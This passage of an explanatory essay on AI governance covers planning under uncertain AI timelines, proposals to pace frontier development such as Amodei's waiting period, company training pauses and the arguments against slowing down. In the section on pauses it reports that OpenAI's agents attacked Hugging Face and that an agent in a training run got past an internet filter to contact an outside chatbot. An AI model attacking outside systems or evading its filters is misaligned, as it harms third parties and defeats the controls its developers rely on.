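| Small emergency team and early reform | 45 | 60 |

If the date were known, another plan would always score higher than the mixed plan, but by at most 20 points. The emergency programme could fall 70 points short of the best plan for the date, and the reform 55. The mixed plan also has the highest average score for anyone who puts the chance that the date is 2027 between a third and about 77%, so people who disagree considerably about dates could still agree on it.

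Preparations that depend on slow physical work should usually come first. Chan and colleagues note that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to each patient. In software, defenders can use AI to work almost as fast as attackers. A government with limited money might therefore spend more of it now on medical defences than on fixing software flaws that later AI could fix quickly.

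Some of their other suggestions would be useful on almost any timetable. Governments could write emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. They could also run war games, learn to use AI safely in their own work, and give citizens' groups access to AI that can detect when governments use the technology unlawfully.

The main weakness of working in parallel is that the same few experts often have to do all the work. Ten programmes with two specialists each may all fail where three with seven each would have succeeded. Some steps also cannot start early, as the EU found when companies needed technical standards before they could comply with its rules for high-risk systems.

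Robust planning is also limited because it compares the plans people have, and all of them may be poor if AI advances quickly. According to thezvi, no plan he has seen would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. If he is right, preparing harder will not be enough, and the only good option for 2027 is to gain more time.

### Slowing AI to fit the decision delay

Slowing AI lengthens the decision horizon instead of shortening the response delay. For example, if a government needed two years to respond and could cope with no more than eightfold growth in that time, horizons would have to double every eight months instead of every four. The procedure is to estimate the delay, calculate the fastest pace it allows, and hold companies to that pace until the government has finished responding.

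Many people who build AI now support some form of this. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). The September article by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and the leading AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

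One proposal starts with companies reporting how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between people and computing power, and any incidents involving internal models. Independent evaluators might test a model before internal use, which is when the feedback loop begins, rather than before its public release.

Governments could allow further development only if safeguards are adequate, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. For example, a regulator might let the top ECI score rise by no more than 15 points a year, about the recent pace. But a developer knows a model's score only after training it, and models can be more capable than their scores indicate. The limit would therefore need a margin for error, and inspectors who could see what companies were training.

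### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and urged people to "make wise use of the time we gain" (quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). He wanted companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

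In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. He opposes a complete stop because he thinks it is infeasible, would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would sacrifice great benefits.

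Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to improve later ones. He recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days and may lengthen the period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

How much a waiting period slows progress depends on how long each generation of models would otherwise take. The table shows the number of generations per year if the whole wait is added to that time.

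| Time per generation without a wait | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait hardly matters while a generation takes three months. It would matter much more in an intelligence explosion, because it would limit a company to 26 generations a year, however fast its AI worked. A 90-day wait, the longest Amodei recommends, would limit it to about four. These waits restrict progress less than they appear to, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime and a company might achieve more with each generation. Even with a 90-day wait, a government that takes two years to make a decision would face about eight generations in that time.

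### Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies have already shown that they can stop work quickly. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in another run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

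These pauses followed incidents, whereas a trigger should fire before harm occurs. OpenAI also decided for itself what to pause and when its safeguards were good enough to resume. The pauses are good evidence that a company can act within days, but weaker evidence that it would act that quickly on a warning sign alone.

Anthropic's most recent delay came closer to that. The company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. If it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January, it plans to extend the training delay.

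Six weeks is short compared with most decision delays. At a four-month doubling time, AI's time horizon grows by about 30% in six weeks, so a six-week delay would avoid roughly that much growth if nothing else at the company improved. The delay gave engineers time to fix known weaknesses, but a parliament could do little in six weeks unless it already had a bill ready.

A long delay would also be expensive for a company with Anthropic's bills. Observer reports that $70.7 billion of its spending commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, or about $8 billion every six weeks. The company can use idle research chips to serve customers, so it wouldn't lose all of that. But investors who paid for faster progress may object if the delay lasts much longer.

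In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that even the safety standards Anthropic aims for are far too low. He also points out that by trying to lead the industry, Anthropic encourages its competitors to race. Others, by contrast, don't want to slow down at all.

### The case against slowing down

President Donald Trump and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang rejected Amodei's call, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it, according to The Indian Express. Trump said in late September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reports. His administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat. Six of them signed an accord with him in September that covers internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

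Huang had disagreed with Amodei before. At VivaTech in Paris in June 2025, he argued that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, but this doesn't make him wrong. Openness would help outsiders check what companies do, and secrecy is one of the main obstacles to any plan in which a government relies on company data. However, openness could also speed up the loop between developers, because anyone can copy a published method.

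Delay also does harm. Chan and colleagues accept that fast progress could bring medical cures years or decades earlier. A short slowdown in model training would probably delay most cures by less than its own length, since researchers would still be testing earlier discoveries in patients. A slowdown of many years would do much more harm. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse the power to slow AI research, for instance by restricting every company except one it favours.

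Competition is the strongest practical objection to slowing down alone. If a company leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week pause uses up half its lead. Even if all the leading American companies paused, others might not. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the developers of open models kept going at the same pace, a four-month pause would let them catch up. The pause would still have delayed the most advanced AI by four months, but the companies that paused would no longer be ahead.

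An agreement among all the leading developers would avoid this, but only if each could check that the others were complying. A company can hide software research much more easily than a new factory. An inspector who sees a data centre running at full power can't tell from that alone whether the chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare verification tools before they negotiate. They also recommend studying two American regulators as examples: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks.

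AI evaluators don't yet have comparable powers. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access like that of employees. But companies still decide whom to admit, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says the arrangement falls far short of the independence of bank examiners. A waiting period depends on the same kind of access. To confirm that Anthropic had kept to its 14-day waiting period, an evaluator would have to see which models its researchers used and for what purpose, and be free to report a violation without the company's permission.
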